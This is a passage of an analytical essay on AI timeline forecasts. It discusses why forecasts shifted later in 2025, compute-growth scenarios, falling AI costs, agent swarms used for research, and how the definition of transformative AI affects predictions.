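In 2025, many forecasters moved their AGI dates later, partly because they had begun to see signs of a barrier between checkable work and everything else. Wiblin (2026) describes the shift in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, a podcast episode from the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours. At the start of the year, the first reasoning models had made people very optimistic, and forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected a strong form of AGI in July 2031. By January 2026, they expected it in November 2033.

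A revision to the model behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI fully automates AI research in 2027, also moved the model's dates back by one to two years. The original model had left out the fact that improvements become harder to find as a field matures. Even at publication, *AI 2027* described faster progress than its team expected. They thought an AI better than any human programmer would arrive about a year and a half later than in the story.

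One of the reasons Wiblin gives for the wider change is that models trained to reason about mathematics and programming did not become as good at messier work as developers had hoped. They improved at mathematics, but they did not suddenly become able to book a flight or organize an event. A senior employee at an AI company told him that this had lengthened their own timeline, because it ruled out one route to very rapid progress.

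Another reason was that more than two thirds of the reasoning models' improvement seemed to come from letting them think for longer. Developers could increase thinking time from nothing to a minute, but the world did not have enough chips to give every question 10 or 100 minutes. People also noticed that models were improving faster in demonstrations than in offices, and that they did not learn on the job as a new employee would.

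The Metaculus date moved by two years and four months. In the worked example, giving the barrier a weight of 40 percent moves the date by about that much. But the forecasters had other reasons for changing their forecasts too, so the size of the change doesn't show how likely they thought a barrier was.

Some of these reasons now look weaker. Analysts expected slower progress in 2026, but METR's time horizons grew faster. The concern about messy work has held up better, since models did poorly on METR's judgment tasks in November. The dates Wiblin reports predate the mathematical proofs of 2026, so they are more useful as a record of why people changed their minds than as a current forecast.

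### When computing grows more slowly

Wiblin and Demski both expect the yearly chance of a breakthrough to fall if none has come by about 2030. AI companies have grown by taking chips, electricity and engineers from the rest of the economy, and by 2032 they may already be using so much that little is left to take. Wiblin imagines the next model costing $1 trillion or even $10 trillion to train. Investors might refuse to pay for it unless AI had already begun to replace human labor on a very large scale.

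The growth rates that Genewein and colleagues use allow a rough calculation of what this would do. They estimate that the computing one can buy for a dollar grows by a factor of 1.5 per year, spending on it by a factor of 2.5, and the efficiency of algorithms by a factor of 3. Multiplied together, these give the growth in *effective compute*, which counts a better algorithm as if it were additional hardware. The table shows how long a thousandfold increase would take if some of this growth stopped:

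| What continues to grow | Growth per year | Time to a thousandfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware, spending and algorithms | 11.25-fold | 2.9 years |
| Hardware and algorithms | 4.5-fold | 4.6 years |
| Hardware and spending | 3.75-fold | 5.2 years |
| Hardware only | 1.5-fold | 17 years |

The middle rows are probably too optimistic, because researchers need computing power to test new algorithms, and companies have less reason to buy hardware if algorithms stop improving.

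A slowdown causes less delay if transformative AI is already close when the slowdown begins. Suppose transformative AI takes a millionfold increase in effective compute from the level of 2026. At the full rate of growth, this takes 5.7 years. If spending stops growing after four years, it takes 6.7 years, only one year longer, because most of the increase has already happened. If algorithms also stop improving, it takes about 14 years. Nobody knows whether a millionfold increase is the right figure, or whether any amount of compute would be enough without new ideas.

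A different kind of barrier could make such a slowdown much worse. If language models stopped improving in 2028 and researchers needed four years to find a replacement, they would be developing it after the period of fastest growth. Alexander expects progress to resume where it left off and at the same speed, but it might resume more slowly if investors had lost confidence in the meantime.

Governments or companies could also choose to slow AI development. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for regulation and a broader slowdown. President Trump rejected new rules. A deliberate slowdown would delay transformative AI, but it would not be evidence of a limit on what AI can do.

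### How much could change without better models

AI could transform the economy even if its abilities never improved again, because existing abilities would become much cheaper. Genewein and colleagues call this "cognitive industrialization". They expect better hardware and more efficient software to make a fixed amount of AI work at least four times cheaper every year, even if investment stopped growing. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years, $15,000 in eight and less than $1,000 in ten.

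*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* reports that about ten thousand agents worked for 88 hours on OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, and cites an outside estimate that a customer would have paid between several million and about ten million dollars for the run. If the price was $10 million, the same work would cost about $10,000 in five years and $10 in ten. An ordinary engineering firm could then use as much computing on a minor design problem as OpenAI used on one of the most famous questions in mathematics.

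Actual prices might fall more slowly. Competitors, such as attackers and defenders in cybersecurity, may always need the newest and most expensive models. Developers may also keep much of the new computing power for their own research.

For *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Sergey Gusev and David Bernal Neira gave groups of agents a research topic, or a whole field, and told them to make progress. The subscriptions cost $800 per month, and within weeks the agents had written more than the two researchers could review in months. Gusev and Bernal Neira think that if AI stopped improving today, agents could still automate a large part of routine theoretical research, and output would grow for a while as prices fell. But they would give up their forecast that agents will move far ahead of people.

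The need to check AI output also limits how much falling prices help. The paper cites a survey of 637 scientists in which 46 percent of those who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of the time they save on checking its output. Suppose an AI system writes an analysis for $1 and an expert charges $100 to check it. If the AI's price drops to $0.25, the total falls only from $101 to $100.25. Falling prices therefore make the most difference where a program can check the answer or where mistakes do little harm. If models never stopped making errors, those errors would limit how widely people could use AI as well as how capable it became.

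Whether all this would count as transformative depends on the definition. If transformative AI means automating a substantial fraction of cognitive labor, existing abilities might be enough once they are cheap and companies know how to use them. Reliable work without supervision is a much higher standard, and Anthropic's models did not reach it in any of the research the company measured.

A tenfold acceleration of world economic growth, from about 3 percent per year to about 30 percent, is harder still. Suppose AI made 60 percent of all work practically free, while the other 40 percent took as much human effort as before and every product needed both kinds. If people moved into the remaining work, output could rise to at most 2.5 times its old level. That increase would sustain 30 percent growth for only three and a half years. Spread over two decades, it would add less than 5 percentage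 points per year. For growth to stay at 30 percent, AI would have to take over more and more of the remaining work or make a steady stream of discoveries.

The definition of transformative AI can therefore affect the forecast more than the probability that the barrier exists. Suppose that, under the easier definition, transformative AI has a 40 percent chance of arriving by 2030 and an 80 percent chance by 2035 if the barrier exists, compared with 50 and 90 percent if it doesn't. A 30 percent chance that the barrier exists then lowers the overall chances only to 47 percent by 2030 and 87 percent by 2035.
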